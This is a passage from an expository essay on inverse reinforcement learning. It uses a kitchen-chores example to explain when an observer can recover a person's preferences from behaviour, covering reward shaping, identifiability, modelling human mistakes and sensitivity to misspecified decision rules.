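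Oddly, then, someone who sometimes departs from their favourite order reveals more of their ranking than someone who never does. Suppose the person in the kitchen would keep to the proportions of seven, two and one for ever, and doesn't discount within an evening. Under softmax choice, the logarithm of the ratio between two frequencies, or log-odds, equals the difference in value:

DSR over SDR: log(7/2) = 1.25

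SDR over SRD: log(2/1) = 0.69

The neighbour who does DSR every evening shows only that DSR comes first, however long an observer watches.

The log-odds also rank policies that mix the orders. If SRD is worth 0, then SDR is worth 0.69 and DSR is worth 1.95. A coin toss between DSR and SRD is worth 0.97 on average, so this person would choose it over getting SDR for certain. We couldn't predict that choice if we knew only that the person prefers DSR to SDR and SDR to SRD. These inferences require knowing that the person's departures follow the softmax rule. If the departures came from distraction and had nothing to do with value, we couldn't learn anything about what the person wants from the two-to-one ratio.

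An observer doesn't need to infer a separate reward to get this ranking. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the logarithm of each action's probability can serve as a substitute reward, because it produces the same behaviour and the same differences in value between policies. In the kitchen, the substitute rewards add up to −0.36 for DSR, −1.61 for SDR and −2.30 for SRD. These are the perfect clone's losses with their signs reversed, so the gaps are again 1.25 and 0.69. As long as the kitchen doesn't change, an accurate clone of a softmax chooser therefore contains as much information about the ranking of policies as any inferred reward.

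The simplest way to get the missing information about someone like the neighbour is to ask. Asking once whether they prefer SDR or SRD would tell an observer something that watching any number of DSR evenings could not. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) notes that even unlimited demonstrations by a near-optimal expert can't put all possible trajectories in order, whereas comparisons between pairs of trajectories can. Its method trains a reward on both kinds of data. Using this method, a simulated robot hand learned to turn a pen from only a few observed demonstrations, which none of the earlier methods it was tested against could do.

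### When the kitchen changes

The neighbour may want the dishes done as early as possible, or they may want to put off sweeping for as long as they can. Sweeping has to come before the rubbish, so it can come second at the latest, and only DSR puts it there. Both motives therefore lead to DSR every evening.

Suppose the neighbour moves to the house with the back door, where all six orders are possible. Someone who wants the dishes done early will do DSR or DRS. Someone who is putting off sweeping will do DRS or RDS. An imitator that kept doing DSR would suit the first person but make the second person sweep earlier than necessary.

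The person who varies the order is a little easier to read. Someone who cared only about putting off sweeping would do SDR and SRD equally often, since both begin with the broom, but this person does SDR twice as often. A mild reluctance to take out the rubbish before washing up is enough to explain the difference, though. Consider two reward functions, again without discounting:

- Dishes early: washing up is worth 1.95 as the first job, 0.69 as the second and nothing as the third.
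- Sweeping late: sweeping costs 1.25 for every job that is still to come, and taking out the rubbish before washing up costs 0.69.

Under softmax choice, both predict exactly 70, 20 and 10 per cent in the old kitchen. They come apart in the new house.

| Order | Old kitchen, either reward | New house, dishes early | New house, sweeping late |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSR | 70% | 35% | 14% |
| SDR | 20% | 10% | 4% |
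| SRD | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| DRS | not possible | 35% | 49% |
| RDS | not possible | 10% | 24% |
| RSD | not possible | 5% | 7% |

An observer who watched the person in the old kitchen every evening for a lifetime could not choose between the last two columns, because the person never had the chance to sweep last.

Skalse and Abate prove that the guarantee can also fail when the states and actions stay the same but the results of the actions change. However small the change, some rewards that fit the old behaviour perfectly will have different best policies in the new environment. In their example, a walker moves on a slippery grid. A step to the right takes the walker straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work in the same way. One reward function that fits this example gives 1 for each of those three moves. Another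 gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 for a step to the right, so if moves to the left have the opposite rewards, going right is best under both. Once the ground is dry and every step goes straight, going right is still best under the first reward function, but going left is best under the second.

A change in patience causes the same problem, as long as the person's actions make some difference to what happens next. With the original kitchen rewards, where only clean dishes count, lowering β from 0.9 to 0.8 makes DSR, SDR and SRD worth 10, 8 and 6.4, so DSR is still the favourite. With the shaped rewards, DSR is still worth 10, but SDR is now worth 36 − 0.8 × 30 = 12 and SRD is worth 10.4, so DSR becomes the least preferred. If the potential were 200 instead of 40, even lowering β from 0.9 to 0.89 would stop DSR from being the favourite.

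An interruption can also break the equivalence between the original and shaped rewards. If a phone call ends the evening's work after the first job, the original rewards give 10 for washing up and 0 for sweeping, but the shaped rewards give 10 and 36. The cancellation in the proof works only if the person finishes the task and the bonus is taken back.

These theorems show that, in the worst case, a badly misleading reward fits the record. They don't show that a sensible program would choose it, and few analysts would believe that a person gets a reward of 36 from sweeping first. Skalse and Abate suggest that inference may work better if the true reward is probably simple and the program looks for a simple one. The example of the two motives is more worrying because both are ordinary, and a housemate who knew the person well might believe either.

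### Watching in more than one place

The most direct remedy is to observe the same preferences under different conditions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that an observer can recover a softmax chooser's reward up to a constant from behaviour in two sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains what "sufficiently different" has to exclude. Any wrong reward that fits the first environment is the true reward shaped by some potential Φ, and any that fits the second is the true reward shaped by some potential Ψ. A wrong reward fits both environments only if the two kinds of shaping produce the same rewards. In the kitchen, a potential of 40 made sweeping first worth 36 when β was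 0.9. When β is 0.8, getting 36 takes a potential of 45, but then the next job would lose 45 instead of 40. No potential matches both numbers, so watching the person at both levels of patience would rule out the shaped reward.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) refines these conditions for two or three experts who share a reward but act in different environments, and for two experts in the same environment who differ only in how much they discount future rewards. Rawat and Rust report that a reward the observer can't identify completely will still predict behaviour in a new environment if the tables of transition probabilities from the observed environments are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

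Cao and colleagues assume that the reward depends on the state and the action but not on what happens next, which rules out redistribution. Without that assumption, an observer may need to see people act under more varied conditions. In the walk example, a second forecast with a 75 per cent chance of sun would distinguish the three people, since the walk would then be worth 3, 2 and 1 to them on average. With ten kinds of weather, the observer would need ten suitably different forecasts to work out the value of a walk in each.

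Some environments also reveal more about the reward than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids that have the same reward features but different layouts. A reward learned in one grid works in both, but a reward learned in the second can fail in the first. The kitchen example has the same asymmetry. All three of the old orders are still possible in the house with the back door, so observing evenings there would settle the ranking for both places, while observing evenings in the old kitchen would settle it only for that kitchen.

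If the dishes-early reward were correct, ten evenings in the new house would typically favour it over the sweeping-late reward by about eleven to one, whereas more evenings in the old kitchen would never change the odds. But this assumes that the person wants the same things in both places. Someone who has just moved may have new reasons for doing the dishes first, such as a sink that faces the street. Demonstrations from a second environment also take effort to collect, which is why Villin and colleagues try to choose the most informative ones.

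### Fixing a zero point

Economists often resolve the ambiguity by picking one action in each state, the anchor, and treating its reward as known, usually zero. Kang sets out Magnac and Thesmar's proof that, under softmax choice, this determines every other reward, given the discount factor and the probabilities of what follows each action. The observed frequencies of the actions show how much better or worse each one is than the anchor. Combining these differences with the anchor's known reward gives the value of each state. Subtracting the value of what comes next from an action's total value then gives the action's reward.

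Suppose an economist sets every reward in the old kitchen to zero except the reward for washing up while another job is still waiting. After sweeping, the person washes up twice as often as they take out the rubbish, so washing up second is worth log 2, or 0.69. At the start, they wash up on seven evenings for every three on which they sweep, so washing up first is better than sweeping first by log(7/3), or 0.85. But sweeping first leads to a further choice, worth log(2 + 1), or 1.10. Washing up first must therefore be worth 0.85 + 1.10 = 1.95, which completes the dishes-early rewards.

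A colleague might set the reward for washing up to zero instead. The same steps then give −1.25 for sweeping first and −0.69 for taking out the rubbish straight after sweeping. These values match the sweeping-late account of the old kitchen, apart from a constant. The colleague would report that the person dislikes sweeping, although the first economist reported from the same record that the person is keen on clean dishes.

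Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation and not a restriction, because it doesn't limit the behaviour that the model can represent. That is right for the environment where the data were collected. Predictions about a different environment can depend on whether the anchor's reward is really zero, so the choice of anchor needs separate evidence. In Rust's 1987 study, which applied the economists' model to bus engines, the anchor was replacing the engine, and evidence of its cost came from outside the record of choices. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest that doing nothing, or taking an outside option, may also be a reasonable zero. They generalise the method so that an analyst can fix the average reward under a reference policy instead of the reward for a single action. The person in the kitchen always does all three jobs, so their record contains no evenings of doing nothing to compare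 with.

### Restricting what the reward can depend on

The other way to narrow the choice is to allow only certain kinds of reward. If the reward can't depend on the outcome of an action, redistribution on its own is no longer possible. Skalse and Abate show that some shaping is still possible, because the observer can use the average potential of the next state instead of its actual potential.

Fewer rewards can produce the same behaviour if they depend only on the current state, and Fu and colleagues relied on such rewards for their adversarial method. Kang shows that this method also needs a chain of links joining all the states, where two states are linked if the person could reach either of them in one step from the same place. The kitchen has no such chain, because no state leads in one step to both a state with one finished job and a state with two. An observer could therefore add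 a different constant to the reward at each stage of the evening. These constants don't change the predicted behaviour while every evening includes all three jobs. But the new house also has states that the old kitchen never had, such as the one in which only the floor still needs doing, and the old record contains no evidence of how much the person likes being in that state.

Describing rewards with a few features is meant to fill such gaps, since a feature can apply to a situation that nobody has observed. But the observer can learn a feature's weight only if the available choices vary that feature separately from the others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* proves more generally that what an observer can learn about the reward depends on how the features of the possible trajectories differ. In the old kitchen, "dishes first" and "sweeping not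 first" are both true of DSR and both false of SDR and SRD, so the record determines only the sum of their weights. An analyst who left out one of the two features would get a single answer, but only by choosing the motive in advance.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, make the preference for simple explanations explicit. They start from a formula for every reward that fits a given softmax policy. For any choice of values for each state at each time, the formula gives a reward that produces the observed behaviour. From this infinite set, they pick either the reward that changes least often over time or one that needs the fewest features. They give an efficient, exact algorithm for the first and an approximation for the second. In several simulated grids, the chosen rewards were easier to interpret and transferred better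 than those from existing methods.

Such restrictions help only if the person's true reward satisfies them, and the analyst can't establish that from the record. Even counting features takes judgement, because the dishes-early reward uses one feature if the analyst scores the position of the washing-up, but two if "dishes first" and "dishes second" count separately.

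## Inferring preferences when people make mistakes

The fourth premise is that the person follows the decision rule the observer assumes. Different rewards can fit the same behaviour even when the observer knows the person's rule, and in practice the observer has to guess it. Most methods assume that people always take the best option or follow a softmax rule. Softmax allows for mistakes, but it assumes that people make a mistake less often the more reward it loses them. Many human mistakes are systematic, so people keep making them in the same direction even when they lose a lot of reward.

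### When choice and preference come apart

A choice based on a false belief can be misleading about what the person wants. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) showed people the path of a diner who takes a long route to a vegetarian café, past a noodle shop that is closed. If the diner thought the noodle shop was open, they probably wanted noodles, even though they ate at the café. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. The student missed the deadline because they underestimated the work, as people usually do, and not because they wanted to miss it.

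Temptation causes a different problem. Evans and colleagues imagine someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A program could predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what the smoker values. One could object that the smoker prefers to smoke in the evening and, the next morning, prefers not to have smoked. A program can't determine from the smoking alone which of those preferences should count.

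People may also still be learning. A new tenant might start with the broom every evening for a week before discovering that the hot water runs out early. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated learners on a small grid with 25 possible reward functions, so a random guess would be right 4 per cent of the time. After 181 demonstrations, an observer who assumed the learner's behaviour was already settled gave the true reward a probability barely above 4 per cent. The early demonstrations were the most misleading, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse a task before recording them.

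### Any reward fits any behaviour

An observer might hope to work out the decision rule and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't do this:

1. What a person does is the output of a decision rule applied to a reward function.
2. For any behaviour and any reward function, some decision rule turns that reward into that behaviour.
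3. The observer sees only the behaviour.
4. So no amount of behaviour can rule out any reward function.
5. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest.

They conclude that the observer needs assumptions that can't come from observation alone.

The first premise defines a decision rule as anything that takes in a reward function and outputs a policy, so the term covers every bias and lapse as well as good planning. The second premise follows because, for any behaviour, the rule "do exactly this, whatever the reward" counts as a decision rule and produces that behaviour from every reward function.

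Suppose the neighbour does the dishes, the sweeping and the rubbish in that order (DSR) every evening, and would wash up next if someone else had already swept. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs of rule and reward that all fit this behaviour perfectly. In the first, the neighbour follows the routine regardless of reward, and every reward is zero. In the second, the neighbour is greedy, always taking the action with the highest immediate reward, and gets 1 for each action that follows the routine and 0 for any other. In the third, the neighbour always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and gets −1 for each action that follows the routine and 0 for any other.

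| Decision rule | Total reward for DSR | SDR | SRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the routine whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the highest immediate reward | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Take the lowest immediate reward | −3 | −2 | −1 |

Depending on the account, the neighbour is indifferent among the three orders, likes DSR best or likes it least. The reversal can also be applied to sensible accounts. If the neighbour's actions fit someone who wants clean dishes early and plans well, they fit equally well with someone who hates clean dishes and plans as badly as possible.

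Better prediction can't help to choose between these accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so even a perfect imitator would leave their problem unsolved. Moving the neighbour to the house with the back door doesn't help either. A second environment could distinguish two rewards when the decision rule was known and stayed the same, but if the rule is unknown and can vary from house to house, whatever the neighbour does in the new house fits every reward too.

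This ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to help. Suppose the three orders are worth 10, 9 and 8.1 to the neighbour, and a helper arranges SDR. The neighbour loses 1 compared with the best order. If the true reward is the exact reverse, SRD is best and the neighbour loses 0.9. Whichever order the helper picks, the two losses add up to 1.9, the gap between the best and worst orders, so at least one loss is half that gap or more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite the general result that, for any policy a helper follows, some reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

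### Why simplicity doesn't help

The degenerate pairs look contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler theories to contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something.

Their argument has two steps. First, if a rule and a reward fit the behaviour, a short extra instruction to apply the rule to the reward will produce it. The shortest description of the behaviour therefore can't be much longer than the shortest description of any pair that fits. Second, a few more instructions, such as "ignore the reward and do this", turn the behaviour into each degenerate pair. If the shortest program for a sensible account of the neighbour is 1,000 bits long and these conversions take 50 bits in all, each degenerate pair needs at most 1,050 bits, and perhaps far fewer. Reversing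 the sensible account takes little more than two minus signs, so its opposite is about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a sensible account of a human being is much more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the degenerate pairs. A sensible account has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account also has to define what counts as a mistake. People disagree about this both between and within cultures, and some change their minds after hearing an argument.

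The conjecture is plausible when applied to everything a person does in a lifetime. It is less plausible in the kitchen example, where "the neighbour wants the dishes done early and acts accordingly" is about as short as any alternative. But even if the accounts are only equally simple, the fourth premise is doubtful, because the observer still can't choose between them.

### Objections and replies

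A program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible account and every other account takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. Their proof covers languages in which certain basic operations are short, such as picking the largest number from a list or reversing a sign. They think reasonable languages should have this property, although what makes a language reasonable is an open problem. The objection limits the theorem but doesn't help the observer much, because the observer would have to know the sensible account already to design a language that favours it.

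Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Requiring only the reward to be simple allows the first degenerate pair, whose rewards are all zero, and requiring only the rule to be simple allows the other two. Requiring the rule and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but it could still allow a combination of them in which the neighbour starts with the dishes whatever the reward and acts greedily for the rest of the evening. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

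A more promising objection is that people infer one another's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. One example might be that people who miss a deadline usually wanted to meet it.

Psychology can make some of these assumptions more precise. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built models from the mental shortcuts that people use when deciding which of two patients should get a kidney. Some people consider only whether a patient has any dependants, not how many. Others count how many features favour each patient. The models predicted people's choices at least as accurately as earlier ones,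 but they don't establish why someone uses a shortcut. Someone who treats one dependant the same as four may believe that the number is morally irrelevant, or may be saving effort. A program that corrected for the shortcut would serve the person's values if they were saving effort, but override them if they believed the number was irrelevant.

Experiments on bias face the same difficulty, because a researcher has to know what participants want before calling a choice a mistake. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) give this as one reason for studying simulated people. If experimenters misjudged how biases affect what people do or what they say they want, they would also misjudge those people's preferences and have no way to notice.

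If all the accounts predict the same actions, someone who identifies preferences with patterns in choice can say that there is no fact about which one is true, and that the neighbour's preference for DSR is simply the pattern. On the mental-state view, the accounts describe different minds, and evidence about how the person reaches decisions could help to tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat her cards, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice stays in. She may want the money and be judging by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be judging by his confidence. These two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, but both explain what she does. If we could read the procedure in her head and understood what each part of it stood for, we could see whether she was estimating her chances from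 the cards or from Bob's confidence.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as a case of David Hume's argument that no "ought" follows from an "is". That description seems right for the judgement that the smoker's cigarette was a mistake. It fits Alice less well, because whether she wants the money is a question of fact, even if we can't answer it from her actions.

Paul Christiano argued in 2015 that even unlimited data would not solve the problem. *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* considers a system that observes its user, infers the user's preferences and then tries to make the world better according to them. In the "easy" version of the problem, the system has unlimited computing power and complete data on human behaviour. Christiano sees the difficulty as finding a policy better than the one the system is learning from. The model that best predicts a person also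 predicts the person's mistakes, so to do better than the person, the system needs to know which actions were mistakes. In the kitchen example, a helper that had watched unlimited evenings still couldn't tell whether starting with the broom was a mistake it should prevent.

### Attempts to model mistakes

Researchers had already begun to build assumptions about mistakes into their models before Armstrong and Mindermann's paper. Evans and colleagues modelled people who give in to temptation, using hyperbolic discounting. A reward U that is d steps away is worth

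U / (1 + kd)

where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, and Alice, now a diner, values a meal at the vegetarian café at 10 and a doughnut at 4. The doughnut shop is three steps along the road and the café is five. When she sets out, the doughnut is worth 4/4 = 1 to her and the café 10/6 = 1.67, so she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 4 and the café, now two steps away, is worth 10/3 = 3.33, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call someone like Alice naive, because she doesn't foresee this. A "sophisticated" diner, Beth, has the same tastes but knows that the short route will end in a doughnut. She takes a seven-step detour to the café, which is worth 10/8 = 1.25 to her at the start, more than the doughnut.

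Their program calculated the probability of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and random error, given the diner's path. In one test, a diner went to the doughnut shop twice and took the long way to the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the café, while a model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three paths, 54 per cent judged that the diner preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so they may have been evenly split. Because the diner was invented, the test could show only that the program's inferences are somewhat like people's. The model also counts the value before discounting as the real preference. This is a normative assumption, because it favours what Alice wants as she sets out over what she wants at the door.

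Shah and colleagues tried to learn the mistakes from data instead of specifying them. They simulated 12 demonstrators moving through mazes, including ones who were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation, and trained a neural network to act as the decision rule. To avoid the impossibility result, they assumed that each demonstrator used the same rule in similar mazes. They also assumed either that the rule was close to optimal or that the observer knew the reward in some of the mazes. They then tested each inferred reward by planning with it and measuring what fraction of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

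The results for the demonstrator who always acted optimally show how far prediction and preference can diverge:

| Method | Actions predicted in new mazes | Share of possible reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the best action every time | 61.3% | 87.3% |
| Assume softmax choice | 59.8% | 73.9% |
| Learn the rule where the reward is known | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Learn rule and reward together, starting near optimal | 63.6% | 88.5% |
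| Learn rule and reward together, with no such start | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The last method predicted actions best for all 12 demonstrators, but its inferred rewards were almost useless. They earned the same 2.6 per cent for every demonstrator, which suggests that the network had learned to reproduce the behaviour without using the reward, much like the first degenerate pair. Starting from a near-optimal rule prevented this. With that start, the method earned an average of 86.4 per cent across all the demonstrators, compared with 79.7 per cent for assuming softmax choice and 67.0 per cent for assuming the best action. But neural networks were imprecise planners. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact model of the optimal demonstrator, the score rose to 98.1 per cent. They concluded that the network's imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

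Chan and colleagues asked how much an observer can learn from someone whose mistakes the observer understands perfectly. They simulated eight kinds of departure from perfect planning, such as short-sightedness, over-optimism and the illusion of control. In small random environments, seven of the eight could, at the right strength, make the reward easier to infer than perfect planning did.

A driving simulation shows why. A driver had to merge into traffic, and an observer had to work out which of four reward functions the driver had. An observer who considers all four equally likely has an average log loss of log 4, or 1.39. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved similarly under all four, and the loss was still 1.38. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged normally otherwise. The loss fell to 0.69, the same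 as for an observer who has narrowed the four reward functions to two.

The advantage depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues' observer assumed softmax choice but the person was biased in some other way, the inferred reward could be worse than a guess made without watching the person. Suppose a short-sighted walker takes a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one farther away. The softmax observer concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more to the walker. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often still gave much better results than assuming softmax choice.

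People's choices while they are still learning can reveal their preferences for a similar reason. Giles and Chan describe two buttons that each produce an apple or a banana with equal probability. Someone who knows this has no reason to favour either button, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. Someone who is still learning will tend to press the same button again after getting the fruit they like and switch after getting the other. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves a related result about people who must choose between two actions without knowing all the facts. A doctor who treats patients only when the chance of illness is above 20 per cent appears to regard a missed illness as four times as bad as needless treatment. Clear-cut cases wouldn't reveal this, because almost any doctor would decide them the same way. The paper shows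 that uncertain cases can also identify the preferences of some people who don't decide optimally.

### Language models with known instructions

Researchers rarely know what real people want, so they can't easily check an inferred preference against the truth. Language models are a partial substitute, because researchers can tell them what to value. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts gave three models 24 personas, such as one that cares only about the environment. The models then played three games with a scripted partner, and the prompt stated the partner's rule. In one game the players could contribute to a common fund, in another they had to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, and in the third they drew on a resource that could run out.

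Abels and colleagues gave every outcome a value of

m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE

where X is the model's own earnings, Y the partner's earnings and E the effect on the environment. The weights m, q and e measure concern for money, equality and the environment, and a is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner. The sizes of m, q and e add up to one. On each turn the model chose one of eleven actions, with probability

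(1 − ε)[(1 − ω)p_full + ωp_one] + ε/11

Here p_full is the probability of the action if the model plans to the end of the game, and p_one is the probability if it plans only one round ahead. The model plans one round ahead with probability ω and picks an action at random with probability ε. Three more parameters allow for impatience, inconsistent choice and a tendency to repeat the previous action. Abels and colleagues estimated all these parameters together with the preference weights.

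The estimated weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.92, 0.89 and 0.87 in the three games. Recovery was best at the extremes. Personas told to care only about reducing inequality, a weight of 1, had an average estimate of 0.98. In the middle of the range, the estimates were almost the same for different intended weights. Personas with intended money weights of 1/3 and 1/2 had estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. Recovery also varied by game. Personas told to care only about the environment had estimated environmental weights of 0.88 and 0.99 in the first two games but 0.42 in the shared-resource game. In that game, restraint can raise a player's own earnings as well as protect the resource, so a selfish player and an environmentalist may sometimes act alike. The models may also have followed the instruction less closely there.

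The estimates predicted unseen choices better than the instructed weights did, even after Abels and colleagues refitted the mistake parameters for those weights. Leaving out the mistake parameters made predictions worse. A fit from one game usually predicted the choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the model played optimally for its instructed values.

None of this contradicts the impossibility result, because the method excludes the degenerate pairs in advance. Its decision rules can't simply reproduce whatever the model did, its rewards depend only on money, equality and the environment, and it doesn't allow for a player who deliberately picks the actions with the lowest value. It also starts from the expectation that players plan well and rarely choose at random. These are normative assumptions, reasonable for a player following clear instructions in a short game.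 Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting preferences and mistakes together doesn't establish a unique way to separate them.

The general approach could work for people too. Giving mistakes their own parameters keeps the program from treating every poor move as a preference, and varying the scenarios helps separate motives that usually lead to the same action. But the instructions are only a stand-in for what a model values, and people have no such instructions. Researchers also restarted the models with no memory of earlier games and repeated some scenarios ten times, which helped measure how random the models' choices were. A person would remember earlier games and might get bored. People also form their own beliefs about what a partner will do, and the method could mistake an inaccurate belief for a preference. Most people presumably care to some extent about money, fairness and the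 environment, which puts them in the middle of the range, where the method had trouble telling different priorities apart.

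## Whether a small error in behaviour means a small error in the inferred preference

Neither the imitator's behaviour nor the assumed decision rule ever matches the person's exactly. The fifth premise is that small errors in either lead to only small errors in the inferred preference.

The fitted imitator may differ from the person because it learned from too few evenings or because its formulas can't represent everything the person does. The assumed decision rule may also differ from the person's own. More data or a more flexible imitator can reduce the first error, but neither corrects a wrong decision rule. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bounds the effect of errors in the estimated policy when people follow a softmax rule. If they follow some other rule, the method still produces a definite reward, but it may not be theirs.

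Suppose the person in the kitchen follows a softmax rule with a weight on "dishes first", but on one evening in ten is tired and picks an order at random. With a weight of 1.74, this person starts with the dishes on 70 per cent of evenings overall. An observer who doesn't know about the tiredness infers a weight of 1.54, as before. The observer's model matches the 70 per cent exactly, but its weight is too low by 0.20.

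### A preference that barely shows

Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two options worth +0.05 and −0.05 to them. Under softmax choice, they pick the better one with probability

exp(0.05) / (exp(0.05) + exp(−0.05)) = 52.5%

and the other 47.5 per cent of the time. If we swap the rewards, the percentages swap too. The preference is now the exact opposite, but the behaviour has moved by only five points.

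It takes a long record to tell either person from someone who is indifferent. The share of choices that go to one option has a standard error of about √(0.25/n) after n choices. For a gap of 2.5 points to reach the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, n has to be

0.25 × (1.96/0.025)² ≈ 1,500

or about four years at one choice a day. Even then, chance would leave the observed gap below the threshold about half the time. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the preference takes about 3,100 choices.

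In a softmax model, choice probabilities depend on the rewards relative to the randomness in a person's choices. Someone who values these options only 0.1 apart would therefore leave the same record as someone who values them at +5 and −5 but chooses with a hundred times as much randomness, perhaps because of a badly translated menu. If a program acted on the reversed ranking, the first person might not lose much, but the second could lose a lot.

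### How a tiny error can ruin the inference

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask how accurate a model of human behaviour has to be for the inferred reward to be accurate. They describe a reward by a list of parameters θ, such as the weight w in the kitchen. The observer picks the parameters that make the recorded actions most likely under the assumed decision rule. Hong and colleagues measure the error in that rule by the KL divergence between the person's action probabilities and the rule's, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

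One of their theorems shows that a small error in behaviour can mean a large error in the inferred preference when actions lie on a continuous scale, such as how far to turn a dial. For any assumed rule, any set of recorded actions and any limit on the KL divergence, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that limit in every situation but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest that the range of parameters allows, even though the recorded actions are the ones this person is most likely to take.

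A version of their example shows how this can happen. A person sets a dial between 0 and 1, and the reward for setting a is a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ). People with θ near 0 want low settings, and people with θ near 1 want high ones. The observer sees a single setting of 0.99, assumes softmax choice and infers that θ is near 1. But suppose that people with θ near 0 are a billion times more likely than softmax implies to choose a setting in a certain band around 0.99, a trillionth of the dial wide. They still choose a setting in that band only about six times in 10,000, and the KL divergence between their behaviour and softmax is about 0.01. An observer who knew about the band would conclude from the same setting that θ is near 0.

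Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to occur at exactly the recorded actions. The data would also be unrepresentative, because the person almost never chooses the setting 0.99, even though no other setting is more probable. The construction doesn't work in the kitchen example, where a quirk strong enough to hide a clear preference among three orders would noticeably change how often the person follows one of them.

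### A limit on the error

Hong and colleagues also prove a reassuring theorem, which requires the decision rule to be strongly log-concave. This means that if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters, the curve bends downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least some positive constant c. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most

(2/c) × D

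where D is the KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the assumed rule when both use the true reward, averaged over the situations the person encounters.

With unlimited data, the proof takes a few lines. Let L(θ) be the average negative log-likelihood of the person's actions under the assumed rule. The inferred parameters θ̃ minimise L, and L curves upwards by at least c, so at the true parameters θ*

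L(θ*) ≥ L(θ̃) + (c/2)‖θ* − θ̃‖²

The person's own variability sets a lower bound F on L, so L(θ̃) is at least F. By the definition of KL divergence, L(θ*) is F + D. Hence (c/2)‖θ* − θ̃‖² is at most D, which is the result. Hong and colleagues require both the person's rule and the assumed rule to be log-concave, but this argument uses only the curvature of the assumed rule, which the observer can calculate.

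In the kitchen, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of starting with the dishes. If w is between 0 and 3, the curvature is at least 0.082. For the person who is sometimes tired, D is 0.0042, so the squared error is at most 0.10 and the error is at most 0.32. The actual error, 0.20, is within that limit.

The observer can't calculate D, however, because it depends on the true weight. A visible mismatch would show that D is at least that large, but the mismatch at the fitted weight is zero, which doesn't show that D is small. The theorem therefore lets the observer infer a nearly correct reward from a nearly correct decision rule, but not from a near match alone.

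Log-concavity is often plausible. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. But Hong and colleagues also describe a small grid on which going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. Someone who goes up could have a very low θ or a very high one, so the theorem doesn't apply.

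They then work out what the theorem implies for particular biases. If the person's discount factor is β and the observer assumes β̃, D is at most

2kR|β̃ − β| / ((1 − β̃)(1 − β))

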